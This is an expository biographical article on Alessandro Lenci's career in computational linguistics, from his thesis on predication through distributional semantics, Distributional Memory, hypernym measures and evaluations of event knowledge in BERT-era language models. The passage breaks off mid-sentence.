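# Alessandro Lenci, computational linguist at the University of Pisa

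## Training in philosophy and linguistics, and the turn to distributional semantics (1991–2008)

Alessandro Lenci is an Italian linguist, full professor at the University of Pisa and director of its Computational Linguistics Laboratory (CoLing Lab). He works on distributional semantics, which studies and models meaning through the statistics of the contexts in which words occur. In 2008 he was already working on how much of meaning a learner can get from patterns of words alone. The debate on whether language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, understand language depends largely on the same question, because these models learn by predicting words from their context.

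### Predication and verb aspect

According to his *Curriculum*, Lenci earned a philosophy degree at Pisa in 1991, spent a year as acting professor of Italian philology at the University of Helsinki in 1996–97, and received a doctorate in linguistics in 1999 from the Scuola Normale Superiore, a small and selective university also in Pisa. He then worked at the University of Pisa, as a research assistant until 2002 and then as a researcher, at the time the entry rank for permanent staff in Italian universities.

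Pier Marco Bertinetto, a specialist in tense and aspect, supervised Lenci's doctorate. The Scuola Normale Superiore's *Pier Marco Bertinetto* lists the thesis as *On Predication. Categorical and Thetic Structures in Language*, with James Higginbotham of Oxford and the Helsinki logician Gabriel Sandu as external supervisors. The terms "categorical" and "thetic" come from nineteenth-century philosophy. A categorical statement picks something out and ascribes a property to it ("The dog is asleep"), while a thetic statement presents a whole situation at once ("It is raining").

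A year before the thesis, Lenci (1998), in *The Structure of Predication*, examined sentences whose predicate is not a verb, such as "Anna is tired". On the analysis that descends from Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, the predicate "tired" already has a gap for the subject to fill, and the copula "is" adds almost nothing. Lenci argued that the verbal element, and more exactly its tense, links "tired" to "Anna". This partly revives the older view of a sentence as subject, copula and predicate, but it must still explain "I consider Anna tired", where the same two words are linked without a copula.

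His work with Bertinetto concerned aspect, which is whether a verb form presents an event as a completed whole (perfective) or as ongoing or habitual (imperfective). Italian marks the difference in the past tense. In an invented pair of examples, "Nel 1998 Anna prese sempre il treno" is perfective and "Nel 1998 Anna prendeva sempre il treno" is imperfective, but English has to translate both as "In 1998 Anna always took the train". In *Aspects, Adverbs and Events* (2000), Lenci and Bertinetto asked how an adverb like "always" interacts with the verb form, since both can quantify over occasions. They thought that neither could replace the other. The perfective sentence makes an accidental generalisation, that Anna happened to take the train on each occasion that year. The imperfective sentence makes a non-accidental one, from which a listener may infer what Anna would have done on one more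 occasion.

Bertinetto and Lenci also held that perfective forms do not allow a habitual reading. Boneh and Doron disagree, arguing that the Romance languages do have perfective habituals. In *Iterativity vs. habituality (and gnomic imperfectivity)*, Bertinetto and Lenci distinguish habit from mere repetition by requiring that a habit be a characterising property of someone or something. Under this definition, the dispute is about whether a given perfective sentence ascribes such a property or only reports that something happened many times.

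### Hand-built lexicons

Lenci's other early subject was the computational lexicon, a dictionary that a program can use. In 1998 he visited James Pustejovsky at Brandeis University. Pustejovsky's theory of the Generative Lexicon describes a noun by four qualia roles, which cover what kind of thing it names, what the thing consists of, how it comes about and what it is for. An extended version of that scheme became the basis of SIMPLE, a project that the European Commission funded and Antonio Zampolli coordinated from Pisa. *SIMPLE Work Package 2 Linguistic Specifications* (Lenci, Busa et al., 2000) sets out the design. Lenci is listed first in the specification group, and the title page names Pustejovsky as a collaborator, so the visit very probably contributed to the project.

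The plan was for about 10,000 word meanings in each of twelve languages: 7,000 for nouns, 2,000 for verbs and 1,000 for adjectives. Nicoletta Calzolari, in *Building Harmonised Semantic Lexicons*, called it the first attempt, to the team's knowledge, at wide-coverage semantic lexicons for so many languages on one common model. Eighteen institutions had to produce compatible entries. They therefore shared an ontology (a hierarchy of types of meaning) and a library of templates. A lexicographer chose the type for a word sense and filled in the slots of its template. Lenci, Calzolari and Zampolli, in *From Text to Content*, give "violin" as a sample:

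| Slot | What it records | Entry for "violin" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic type | Place in the shared ontology | Instrument |
| Formal role | Kind of thing | Musical instrument |
| Constitutive role | Parts and material | Strings; wood |
| Telic role | User and purpose | Violinist; playing |

The relations are useful because they are labelled. If "musical instrument" fills the formal role of "violin", a program can conclude that anyone who bought a violin bought a musical instrument. Labels can also distinguish the senses of one word. The wings of an aeroplane, a bird and a building are all parts, but only the first two are used for flying, and each belongs to a different whole.

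Lenci and colleagues wrote that hand-made resources often cost too much and take too long to build, and that some of what they should contain lies beyond what people can consciously describe. They also argued that because meanings "live and arise in linguistic contexts", a lexicon has to follow how words behave in actual texts and cannot stay a fixed stock of definitions. Under SIMPLE's specifications, lexicographers were already meant to consult corpora, large collections of text, because introspection can mislead. Lenci next worked with Simonetta Montemagni and Vito Pirrelli on getting programs to acquire the information automatically. They were also his co-authors on *Testo e computer* (2005), an Italian introduction to computational linguistics.

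Lenci also made research visits before and after this change. Sandu, his host in Helsinki in 2000, had been an external supervisor of his thesis, and the stay seems to have continued the logical work on predication and quantification. In 2008 he visited Charles Fillmore in Berkeley. Fillmore had developed frame semantics, which describes a word through the situation it evokes. "Buy", for example, evokes a buyer, a seller, goods and money. The dblp bibliography *Alessandro Lenci* lists a 2002 paper on multiword expressions that Lenci and Fillmore wrote with others, and a 2010 paper in which Lenci and two colleagues began building an Italian version of Fillmore's frame lexicon through semi-automatic corpus analysis.

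### Words as vectors

The distributional hypothesis holds that words found in similar linguistic contexts tend to have similar meanings, which gives a program a way to link what it can count in a corpus to what words mean. Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, traces the hypothesis to the American linguist Zellig Harris, who observed in the 1950s that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" can replace each other in most contexts. Harris distrusted meaning as a tool of explanation. He proposed to explain sameness of meaning by sameness of distribution, and made no claim about the mind. The idea lost influence in theoretical linguistics when Noam Chomsky's generative grammar turned attention to innate competence. It survived among lexicographers and corpus linguists, and came back in computational linguistics with the statistical methods of the late 1980s.

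A distributional semantic model is a program that builds representations of word meaning from a large body of text. In the simplest case it counts how often each word occurs with each of a set of context words. Suppose, with invented figures, that the contexts are three verbs:

| | chase | eat | drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| cat | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| car | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Each row is a word vector, a list of numbers that stands for a word and records its pattern of use. It is also a point in a space with one dimension per context. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

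cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The length |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts, which is √25 = 5 for all three words. Dog and cat therefore score (4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0) / 25 = 0.96, and dog and car score (4×3 + 3×0 + 0×4) / 25 = 0.48. Because counts are never negative, the cosine ranges from 0 (no shared contexts) to 1 (the same proportions across all contexts). A word's overall frequency doesn't affect the score. If "dog" appeared twice as often, with counts of 8, 6 and 0, its score with "cat" would still be 0.96. Dog and car score above 0 only because both occur with "chase", so similarity depends on which contexts the model counts.

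Real models use thousands of contexts and usually replace raw counts with a measure of how strongly a word and a context are associated. Latent Semantic Analysis, a well-known model of the 1990s, also compresses the table to its most informative dimensions. Unlike the entry for "violin", these vectors have no slots for material or purpose. The information about a word is graded and spread across the whole row, and nobody enters it by hand.

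### One hypothesis in two versions

Lenci's 2008 article opened *From context to meaning*, a special issue of the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* that he edited. The issue included papers by linguists, computer scientists and psychologists. He wanted researchers in these fields to stop ignoring each other, and he thought they were using one name for two different claims.

On the weak version of the distributional hypothesis, contexts are evidence of meaning. Whatever meaning may be, it affects how people use a word, so a linguist can work back from use to meaning. This version assumes only a correlation between the two, and linguists of many schools can accept it. Beth Levin, for example, had sorted English verbs by the constructions they allow. One can say "She broke the window" and "The window broke", but "She hit the window" has no counterpart "The window hit". The verbs that behave like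 "break" turn out to describe changes of state. Lenci was doing similar work on Italian verbs, and in 2008 he and Alessandra Zarcone returned to his earlier interest in aspect, building computational models that classified verbs in context by type of event.

Evidence for the weak version comes from matches between word classes derived from contexts and those people form by meaning. Marco Baroni and Lenci reported some counterevidence in the special issue, parts of meaning that leave no trace in text, when they compared the properties that models extract for a concept with those that people list. The models had trouble with the parts of objects and with typical colours, such as the yellow of bananas, presumably because writers seldom mention what every reader knows. The correlation between context and meaning still holds, but not equally for all parts of meaning.

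The strong version of the distributional hypothesis holds that the contexts in which a person meets a word help to form its meaning in the mind. Lenci takes this idea from the psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles, who proposed in 1991 that a person who repeatedly meets a word abstracts a "contextual representation" of it from those encounters. Lenci adds that this view does not require the learner to be a blank slate, since innate knowledge of syntax might guide which contexts a child attends to.

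Correlations cannot establish the strong version, because the weak one predicts them too. Lenci is therefore a little generous in counting as support a study by Sabine Schulte im Walde and Alissa Melinger, which found that the words people associate with German verbs also tend to occur near those verbs in text. People may associate "swim" with "water", and use the two words together, simply because people swim in water. Experiments by Luca Onnis and colleagues come closer to testing the strong version. "Cause" mostly takes unpleasant objects in English (people cause damage or trouble), and the team found that tendencies of this kind affect how people process sentences. A cleaner test would be to teach people an invented word through text alone, vary only the contexts, and see whether their judgements of its meaning change. If they did not, or if perception and action accounted for everything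 that word statistics seemed to explain, that would be evidence against the strong version. Lenci also held that computer simulations of word learning should be trained on natural, noisy speech to children, not on simple made-up sentences.

Many critics in 2008 thought the strong version had already failed. Their main complaint was that it lacked grounding, the connection of words to perception, action and things in the world. Lenci borrows the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential competence, which is knowing how words connect with other words (for instance, that cats are animals), and referential competence, which is being able to apply words to things. Someone could read many pages about aardvarks, Lenci says, and still not recognise one in a zoo. Supporters of embodied cognition, the view that concepts are rooted in the systems for perceiving and moving, went further.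 In the same issue, Arthur Glenberg and a co-author denied that word statistics play any causal part in meaning.

Lenci accepts the aardvark example but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. He argues that even if many concepts are grounded in the senses, not every part of every concept has to be, and that language is itself part of people's experience. He proposes a "division of semantic labour" in which words like "society" probably owe more to language than "dog" or "walk" do, and people may learn that a lion is an animal mostly through talk. This makes the strong version easier to defend but also harder to test, because almost no single counterexample could refute the claim that contexts shape meaning "in part". The claim becomes a real hypothesis only when someone specifies which part of meaning contexts shape, and Lenci left that question to experiment.

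He was fairly hopeful about composition, the building of sentence meanings from word meanings. The simplest method adds the words' vectors, and because the order of addition doesn't matter, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" get the same vector. Methods that took account of syntax, two of them new that year, could already tell such sentences apart.

Inference worried him more. "John drives a car" implies that John drives a vehicle, but not that he drives a van, and "John drives a vehicle" doesn't imply that he drives a car. "Car", "vehicle" and "van" all have similar vectors, and cosine similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't show which word entails the other. SIMPLE recorded that relation explicitly, but someone had to enter it by hand. The division of labour doesn't solve the problem either, because knowing that cars are vehicles is part of inferential competence, which word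 distributions were supposed to explain. Lenci said that he did not know whether the fault lay with the models of the day or with the distributional hypothesis itself.

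## Distributional Memory, word relations and the CoLing Lab (2009–2016)

One possible fault in the 2008 models was how they stored counts. A table of words against context words records that "soldier" and "gun" occur near each other, but not how the sentence connects them. Lenci and Marco Baroni, then at the University of Trento's Center for Mind/Brain Sciences, set out to keep that connection. They sketched the idea in *One distributional memory, many semantic spaces* (Baroni and Lenci, 2009), presented at a workshop in Athens, and published the full version the next year in the journal *Computational Linguistics*.

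### One store of counts for many tasks

At the time, researchers usually built a new model for each task. A program for finding synonyms compared single words by the words around them. A program for solving analogies compared pairs of words by the phrases that joined them, and its builders had to go back to the corpus to collect those phrases. In *Distributional Memory* (2010), Baroni and Lenci called this approach "one semantic task, one distributional model". They argued that people seem to have a single long-term memory for meanings, which they adapt to each task, so a model that has to go back to its corpus every time is an unlikely model of the mind. Going back to the corpus is also slow. Their own extraction of counts took days, while fitting the result to a new task took an hour or two at most. They wanted to build from text something like WordNet, a hand-built network of English word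 meanings that people have put to many uses its makers never planned.

The corpus contained about 2.83 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of sentences, supplied triples of the form word–link–word. "The soldier used a gun" yields soldier–use–gun. The link can be a verb, a preposition or a grammatical relation such as "object of", and the model also stores each triple in reverse. It then compares the observed count of a triple, *O*, with *E*, the count one would expect if its three parts combined by chance:

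weight = *O* × log(*O* / *E*)

A triple that occurs 40 times when 10 occurrences are expected by chance has a weight of 40 × log 4, or about 55 with natural logarithms. A triple that occurs no more often than expected by chance has a weight of 0.

Baroni and Lenci built three versions. The best, TypeDM, counts the different forms in which a triple appears rather than its occurrences, an idea Baroni had tested with other colleagues. "The fat of the land" is a common but fixed phrase, with only three variants in the corpus, while "fat" and "animal" combined in nine ways ("the fat of the animal", "fats of the animals" and so on). TypeDM therefore gives more weight to the link with "animal", which is more informative about fat.

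The result is a table with three dimensions (a third-order tensor, in mathematical terms), one for the first word, one for the link and one for the second word. Peter Turney had already described word triples in this way, and Baroni and Lenci credit him as their main inspiration. Their own point was that one can flatten the same three-way table into several ordinary ones. They illustrate this with invented weights, some of which are these:

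| | own gun | use gun | own book | use book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sergeant | 73.4 | 51.9 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| marine | 85.3 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| teacher | 9.3 | 4.7 | 48.4 | 53.6 |

The weight of sergeant–use–gun, 51.9, turns up in all four flattened tables, or spaces, each time in a different place:

| Space | Row | Column | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by link–word | sergeant | use gun | Words |
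| Word–word by link | sergeant, gun | use | Pairs of words |
| Word–link by word | sergeant, use | gun | Slots, such as the object of a verb |
| Link by word–word | use | sergeant, gun | Links |

In the first space, the familiar one, the weights above give a cosine of 0.99 for "sergeant" and "marine" and 0.28 for "sergeant" and "teacher". In the second space, the pair sergeant–gun has only two numbers, 73.4 for "own" and 51.9 for "use", and its cosine with teacher–book is 0.98. This is weak evidence that a sergeant is to a gun as a teacher is to a book, because with two links every pair in the small table scores above 0.9 with sergeant–gun. TypeDM has 25,336 links, which makes the comparison much more selective.

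The third space suits the study of Levin's verb classes. If a verb alternates like "break", the nouns in its object slot should resemble the nouns in its subject slot when it has no object. The two sets of nouns should differ for "mince", since its subjects are words like "cook" and its objects are words like "meat". Baroni and Lenci used these similarities in TypeDM to sort 402 verbs into those that alternate like "break" and those that don't. In the fourth space, they started from example pairs of a noun and its purpose, found the links typical of those pairs, and used the links to find new pairs.

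TypeDM can estimate how plausible a noun is as the object of "eat" even if the two never occur together in its corpus. It finds the 20 nouns most strongly associated with that slot, adds up their vectors to make a prototype of what gets eaten, and measures the cosine between the prototype and the new noun's vector. For example, the corpus may contain neither "eat topinambur" nor "eat sympathy", but the vector for "topinambur", a root vegetable, will probably be closer to the prototype than the vector for "sympathy".

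The main scores below are in per cent. "Purity" is the share of nouns that belong to the majority class of their group. F combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that were found.

| Task | TypeDM | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, 80 multiple-choice questions | 76.9 | Best system 92.5; average human test-taker 64.5; chance 25 |
| Analogies, 374 multiple-choice questions | 42.4 | Best system 56.1; human test-takers 57.0; chance 20 |
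| Grouping 402 nouns into 21 classes (purity) | 76 | Best system 79; random grouping 16 |
| Plausibility of 211 verb–noun pairs (correlation with human ratings) | 51 | Best system 60 |
| Qualia roles of 30 nouns (F) | 18.4 | Best earlier system 17.1 |
| Typical properties of 44 nouns (overlap with people's lists) | 19.5 | Best system 23.9 |
| Verbs like "break" against verbs like "mince" | 69.1 | Always guessing "break" 57.7 |

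TypeDM seldom came first, but no rival attempted every task. Baroni and Lenci attributed the larger defeats to rivals' bigger corpora, hand-made resources or more sophisticated machine learning. This is plausible for analogies, where Turney's system scored 56.1 with a corpus of more than 50 billion words but only 37.8 when Baroni and Lenci rebuilt it using their own corpus. It doesn't explain every case, since three of the systems that did better on synonyms used no more text than TypeDM, though their builders had tuned them for the task. Baroni and Lenci also concluded that TypeDM was always at least as good as the rival models they rebuilt, but one of their results contradicts this. When the task was to sort 600 word pairs into 30 fine-grained relations, the rebuilt version of Turney's system got 25.5 per cent right and TypeDM 15.4, a difference far too large to be chance.

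TypeDM beat the earlier automatic systems at identifying qualia roles, but only about a quarter of the roles it proposed matched those that people had given, which gives an idea of how far text alone could replace the lexicographers of SIMPLE. A model that ignored grammar and counted nearby words in the same corpus did well at grouping nouns, and slightly outperformed TypeDM on one set of 83. The links clearly helped by widening the range of tasks a model could do. Without them, it has no object slot of "eat" from which to build a prototype.

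The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, gives Test-of-Time Awards to papers from ten and twenty-five years earlier. "Distributional Memory" won one of the two awards for 2010 papers (ACL 2020). The other winner, by Joseph Turian, Lev-Arie Ratinov and Yoshua Bengio, presented word representations as a general method for semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and much unlabelled text.

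### Telling relations apart

The links in Distributional Memory are connections that a parser finds in sentences, and a link such as "of" can stand for many semantic relations. The model also still compares two words with a single cosine, so the problem from 2008 remained. "Dog" is close to both "cat" and "animal", and the cosine doesn't show how the two relations differ.

The usual tests did not reveal the difficulty. The synonym questions cover one relation, and since there are only 80 of them, one lucky guess is worth 1.25 percentage points. Another popular test, WordSim-353, measures how well a model's scores agree with people's ratings of how similar two words are. When other researchers labelled its pairs by relation, they found that in 92 of the 174 pairs with above-median ratings, the words shared only a topic. A high WordSim score therefore did not show what kind of relatedness a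 model had picked up.

Baroni and Lenci (2011), in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, offered a test set that keeps the relations separate. BLESS contains 200 concrete English nouns, half for living things and half for objects, in 17 classes such as birds, tools and vehicles. For each noun it lists words that stand in one of five relations to it. The entries for "alligator" include these:

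| Relation | Related word |
|---|---|
| Coordinate (another member of the same class) | lizard |
| Hypernym (a more general word) | animal |
| Part, member or material | mouth |
| Attribute | aquatic |
| Event | swim |

BLESS adds random nouns, adjectives and verbs as controls. It normally lists several words for each relation, so that the results depend less on how a model represents any single word. "Robin" has seven hypernyms, from "animal" to the technical "passerine", and a model gets credit for placing "robin" close to any of them. One similarity value per noun gives 200 values for each relation. These show whether a model gives, say, coordinates higher similarity values than parts, and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

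Baroni and Lenci limited BLESS to concrete nouns because people agree most about those. It therefore can't test how models handle abstract words like "society", for which Lenci expected language to matter more. BLESS may also slightly overstate how well distributional models do on attributes and events. Some of the words for those two relations were chosen because they often accompany the noun in a web corpus (such as "hunt" and "kill" for "elephant"), and distributional models find exactly this kind of word.

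Hypernyms matter most for the problem of inference that Lenci had left open in 2008, the step from "car" to "vehicle". He gave a seminar on them in Stuttgart in 2012, during a research visit there. Several measures of the time assumed that a general word occurs in most of the contexts of a specific one, and in many others besides. Lenci had helped to devise one of these, invCL. Let *c*(*u*, *v*) be the share of *u*'s context weights that *v* also has:

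invCL(*u*, *v*) = √(*c*(*u*, *v*) × (1 − *c*(*v*, *u*)))

If "animal" shares 80 per cent of the context weights of "lion", and "lion" shares 10 per cent of those of "animal", then invCL(lion, animal) is √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85, and invCL(animal, lion) is √(0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.14. Unlike the cosine, the measure depends on the order of the words. But its assumption often fails. "Bark" is typical of "dog" but hardly of "animal", since a writer who mentions barking normally calls the animal a dog.

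Enrico Santus, a computational linguist who became one of Lenci's regular co-authors, worked with him on a measure that avoids this assumption. Santus, Lenci and colleagues (2014), in *Chasing Hypernyms in Vector Spaces with Entropy*, looked at how general the contexts themselves are. Entropy measures how evenly a context spreads over different words. If it occurs equally often with *n* words, its entropy is log₂ *n*, so a context with 2 possible words has an entropy of 1 and a context with 32 has an entropy of 5. Let *E*(*x*) be the typical entropy of the contexts most strongly associated with *x*. Then:

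SLQS(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *E*(*x*) / *E*(*y*)

In an invented example, the main contexts of "dog" are "bark", "leash" and "tail", with entropies of 1, 2 and 3, and those of "animal" are "species", "eat" and "move", with entropies of 3, 4 and 5. The median entropy is 2 for "dog" and 4 for "animal", so SLQS(dog, animal) = 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 and SLQS(animal, dog) = 1 − 4/2 = −1. A positive score means that the second word is more general. It doesn't mean that the two words are related, because SLQS(hammer, animal) could also be positive.

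The team tested SLQS on two tasks, identifying the hypernym in a pair and distinguishing hypernym pairs from pairs with other relations. Lenci and his co-authors reported that it beat the other leading measures on both. Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2021), in *More than just Frequency?*, later compared several measures on English and German pairs and found that SLQS had a lower overall accuracy than invCL and two others. But those three mostly made the same predictions as simply choosing the more frequent word, and SLQS was right in cases where they were wrong. This is a fairly strong point in its favour, especially because frequency is a poor guide when the general word is the rarer one, as "mammal" probably is compared with "dog". The criticism came partly from the original team, since Sabine Schulte im Walde co-wrote both papers.

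By 2016 Santus was at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, as were Qin Lu and Chu-Ren Huang, who also worked with Lenci. Santus, Lenci and colleagues (2016) built ROOT9, a system that computes nine features of a word pair from a corpus and learns from labelled examples how to combine them, rather than relying on a single formula. On 9,600 pairs, divided equally among hypernyms, coordinates and random words, it reached an F score of 90.7 per cent, against 57.2 for the cosine. Some of that gain may come from the choice of examples. If "animal" is the general word in many training pairs, a program can learn to label any pair containing "animal" as a hypernym pair without comparing the two words.

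Even so, the work on hypernyms partly settles the doubt of 2008. Part of the trouble with inference came from the cosine, because other calculations on the same sort of data recover some of the direction from specific to general. But they recover only a tendency, which doesn't justify concluding that every car is a vehicle, whereas SIMPLE's hand-made entry did.

### The CoLing Lab

Lenci became associate professor at Pisa in 2011, and from 2012 to 2015 he coordinated the university's doctoral programme in linguistics. According to an older profile on the site of the CoLing Lab, which he already directed, his research in this period covered distributional semantics, Italian verbs and the classification of events. He, Zarcone and Bertinetto combined computer models with psychological experiments to study verbs and events. The lab's database LexIt lists the constructions and kinds of noun that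 programs found with Italian verbs in corpora. Lenci also led the Pisa unit of a national project on Italian word combinations, and in 2015 he succeeded Raffaele Simone of Rome as director of the whole project.

A project on people blind from birth was closer to the dispute over grounding. Giovanna Marotta directed it at Pisa from 2010 to 2012 with Lenci as her deputy, and Baroni and the Pisa researcher Pietro Pietrini took part. The team planned linguistic, computational and brain studies of how such people represent meaning. Baroni and Lenci had found the typical colours of things hard to recover from text. People blind from birth can learn these colours only by being told, so what they know about colour gives some measure of how much language can convey without sight.

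In the CoLing Lab's list of publications, students and younger researchers are usually the first authors. Gianluca Lebani worked with Lenci on verbs and their arguments, Marco Senaldi on idioms, and Lucia Passaro on emotion in language and on tools for public offices. Alessandro Bondielli, Martina Miliani and Giulia Rambelli appear in the later years.

Much of the lab's money came from applied work. SEMPLICE (2013–15), funded by the region of Tuscany, developed language tools for public administrators and citizens and won a prize from the regional council. "Voci della Grande Guerra" (Voices of the Great War) began in November 2015 with a grant from the Italian prime minister's office for the centenary of the First World War. Lenci led it until 2018. The project produced a linguistically annotated corpus of Italian texts about the war, which readers can search by features such as part of speech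 as well as by exact spelling. Lenci, Montemagni and ten colleagues described the corpus in 2020.

Italian computational linguists also formed an association, the Associazione Italiana di Linguistica Computazionale. Lenci's curriculum lists him as a founder and its secretary. He helped to organise the first Italian conference on computational linguistics, CLiC-it, which the CoLing Lab hosted in Pisa on 9–10 December 2014, alongside EVALITA, a regular contest for programs that process Italian, and a national conference on artificial intelligence.

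The CoLing Lab announced that two of its papers won awards for young researchers at the third CLiC-it, in Naples in 2016. In one, Senaldi, Lebani and Lenci used word vectors to compare noun–adjective pairs with variants that swap in other words, in order to estimate how far a pair's meaning follows from its parts. In the other, Martina Rodda, Senaldi and Lenci tracked changes of word meaning in Ancient Greek, for which texts are nearly all the evidence.

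## Sentence meaning, event knowledge and the book with Magnus Sahlgren (2016–2023)

In *Distributional Models of Word Meaning* (2018), a survey of the field, Lenci wrote that the main focus of distributional semantics is the lexicon. The field had done less to explain how word meanings combine into sentence meaning. TypeDM, for example, could build a prototype of what gets eaten, but the prototype stayed the same whoever was eating.

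People use the subject of a sentence to predict what comes after the verb. After "The barber cut the", they expect a different word than after "The lumberjack cut the". Psychologists explain this by event knowledge, the knowledge of who typically does what to whom, which people gain from both experience and language. Lenci wanted to model the part that comes from language. In 2011 he had framed the problem with pairs such as "The journalist is checking the report" and "The mechanic is checking the report". Reports are ordinary things to check, so a program has to combine the verb with its subject to work out that the second sentence is less typical.

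From 2016 Lenci developed this work further with Emmanuele Chersoni and Philippe Blache of Aix-Marseille University. He was a visiting researcher there in 2017. Chersoni, who was first author on the main papers about the resulting model, had moved to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University by 2019 and was still there in 2023. Lenci became full professor at Pisa in 2020.

### Beginning a book

One of their test cases was logical metonymy. *Logical Metonymy in a Distributional Model of Sentence Comprehension* (Chersoni, Lenci and Blache, 2017) uses the example "The author began the book". "Begin" calls for an activity, but a book is a thing, so the reader has to supply the activity. Here it is writing, whereas "The student began the book" would probably mean that the student began reading it. Theories that build the meaning of a sentence only from its words and grammar have difficulty explaining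 this, because no word in either sentence means "write" or "read".

Experiments show that people need more effort to process "begin the book" than "read the book". The usual explanation is that the clash between verb and object sets off a special repair mechanism. *Fitting, not clashing! A distributional semantic model of logical metonymy*, which Lenci wrote in 2013 with Zarcone and two other colleagues, offers the simpler explanation that nouns for things fit poorly as objects of "begin", and that any poor fit takes more effort to process.

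However, a poor fit doesn't identify the missing activity. Pustejovsky's qualia roles narrow it down to writing, which is how a book comes about, and reading, which is what a book is for. A model with a store of typical events can choose between them based on the subject, because authors typically write books and students typically read them. Chersoni, Lenci and Blache reported that their model could both account for the extra effort and identify the hidden activity.

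### The structured distributional model

Chersoni, Santus and colleagues published the full version of the model two years later, in *A Structured Distributional Model of Sentence Meaning and Processing* (2019). They objected to the common practice of representing a sentence by a single vector, because it is hard to recover who did what from that vector. They drew on Discourse Representation Theory, a branch of formal semantics in which each expression takes its meaning from the context so far and then changes that context for the next one.

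The store of events is a graph that a program extracts from about four billion words of parsed text. Its nodes are word vectors, and its links record grammatical relations and how strongly they hold. From "The student is reading the book in the library", the program records the whole event and also its parts, such as students doing something to books. The model then processes a sentence roughly as follows:

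1. "The student" brings up typical objects (book, research, beer) and typical places (library, cafeteria). The model averages the strongest candidates for each slot into a prototype.
2. "drinks" brings up its own typical objects, such as tea, coffee and beer. The model ranks them by their similarity to the prototype from step 1, so that drinks associated with students move up.
3. The ranking also works in reverse. Books and research are unlike anything people drink, so they move down.

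The team left step 3 out of the version they tested, for simplicity. To score a candidate for the next word, *w*, the model adds two cosines:

score(*w*) = cos(*w*, *L*) + cos(*w*, *E*)

*L* is the sum of the vectors of the words so far, and *E* is the prototype for the slot that *w* would fill. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "The student drinks the" the word "book" scores 0.5 on *L*, because books are closely associated with students, and 0.2 on *E*, while "coffee" scores 0.4 and 0.7. Then "coffee" has the higher total, 1.1 to 0.7, although "book" scores higher on *L* alone.

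The main test used DTFit, a dataset that Chersoni, Lenci and others published in 2018. It contains pairs such as "sergeant assigns mission" and "sergeant assigns homework", with people's ratings, from 1 to 7, of how typical each event is. The table gives the correlation between the ratings and the scores for three ways of making the word vectors. "Sum" means the model uses *L* alone.

| Word vectors | Objects: sum | Objects: with events | Places: sum | Places: with events |
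|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| CBOW | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| C-Phrase | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Event knowledge helped every time, but the gain was statistically significant only for objects, and only with CBOW and C-Phrase. The gain did not come simply from adding related words, since the scores for objects fell when Chersoni and colleagues added each word's nearest neighbours to the sum instead. On a second task, matching descriptions such as "device that detects planets" to the right noun ("telescope"), the best score rose from 0.50 to 0.54, the highest yet reported on the dataset, but the difference could have been due to chance.

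These gains over plain addition are modest, and they came from typical events. For atypical events, the correlations stayed the same or fell. One would expect this from a store of typical events, but it leaves open how well the model would handle unusual sentences.

### Testing early language models

By 2019 language models had begun to replace such hand-designed systems. A model that has learned to predict missing words from huge amounts of text might have acquired event knowledge without anyone building a graph. *Did the Cat Drink the Coffee?* (2021), by the Pisa doctoral students Paolo Pedinotti and Giulia Rambelli with Chersoni, Santus, Lenci and Blache, tested this on DTFit. The team turned each item into a sentence, hid one word ("The tailor sewed the ___") and recorded the probability that a language model gave to each candidate. They used two sizes of BERT, a 2018 model that predicts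 a hidden word from the words on both sides; RoBERTa, which has the same design but learned from far more text; and GPT-2, which sees only the preceding words.

The language models' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.74, depending on the model and the slot. The structured model's correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.65 and were clearly worse only for places. This was a good result for a system trained on a small fraction of RoBERTa's 160 gigabytes of text.

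The errors suggested that BERT sometimes followed the verb and ignored the subject. It gave "soup" a higher probability than "cement" as the thing a mason mixes. The paper's title comes from another listed error, though the probabilities printed for that pair actually favour milk over coffee. The team followed this up with smaller tests:

| What the test varied | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A common object of the verb that suits the subject badly (31 pairs) | The truck hit the car / the ball | Right on 25 (large BERT), 22 (small BERT), 17 (structured model) |
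| Atypical events, physically possible or not (616 pairs) | The student climbed the ship / the water | Language models 63–77%; structured model 65–66% |
| A rare synonym for the typical object (39 pairs) | The terrorist released the captive / the book | Large BERT 53%; small BERT 37%; structured model 51% |
| Word order | It was the award that the actor won | RoBERTa's correlation for objects fell from 0.64 to 0.26 |

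BERT did better on the first test than the errors had suggested. Pedinotti and colleagues concluded from the other tests that the models lacked important aspects of event knowledge and depended on frequent words and familiar sentence patterns. The evidence from word order is fairly strong. RoBERTa's top prediction for "It was with the ___ that the guard opened the door" was "gun", while in the ordinary word order it was "key". The evidence from synonyms is weaker because a rare word has a low probability in almost any sentence. BERT could have learned that terrorists release captives and still give "captive" a lower probability than "book". The test used rare words only for the typical objects, which biased every pair against them.

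### Impossible and unlikely events

A larger study dealt with part of this problem by keeping the words the same. In 2020 Lenci was a visiting researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the laboratories of Evelina Fedorenko, who studies how the brain processes language, and Ted Gibson. An MIT seed grant for joint work with Pisa supported the collaboration. Carina Kauf and Anna Ivanova of Fedorenko's group led the study, and Rambelli and Chersoni took part. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom:

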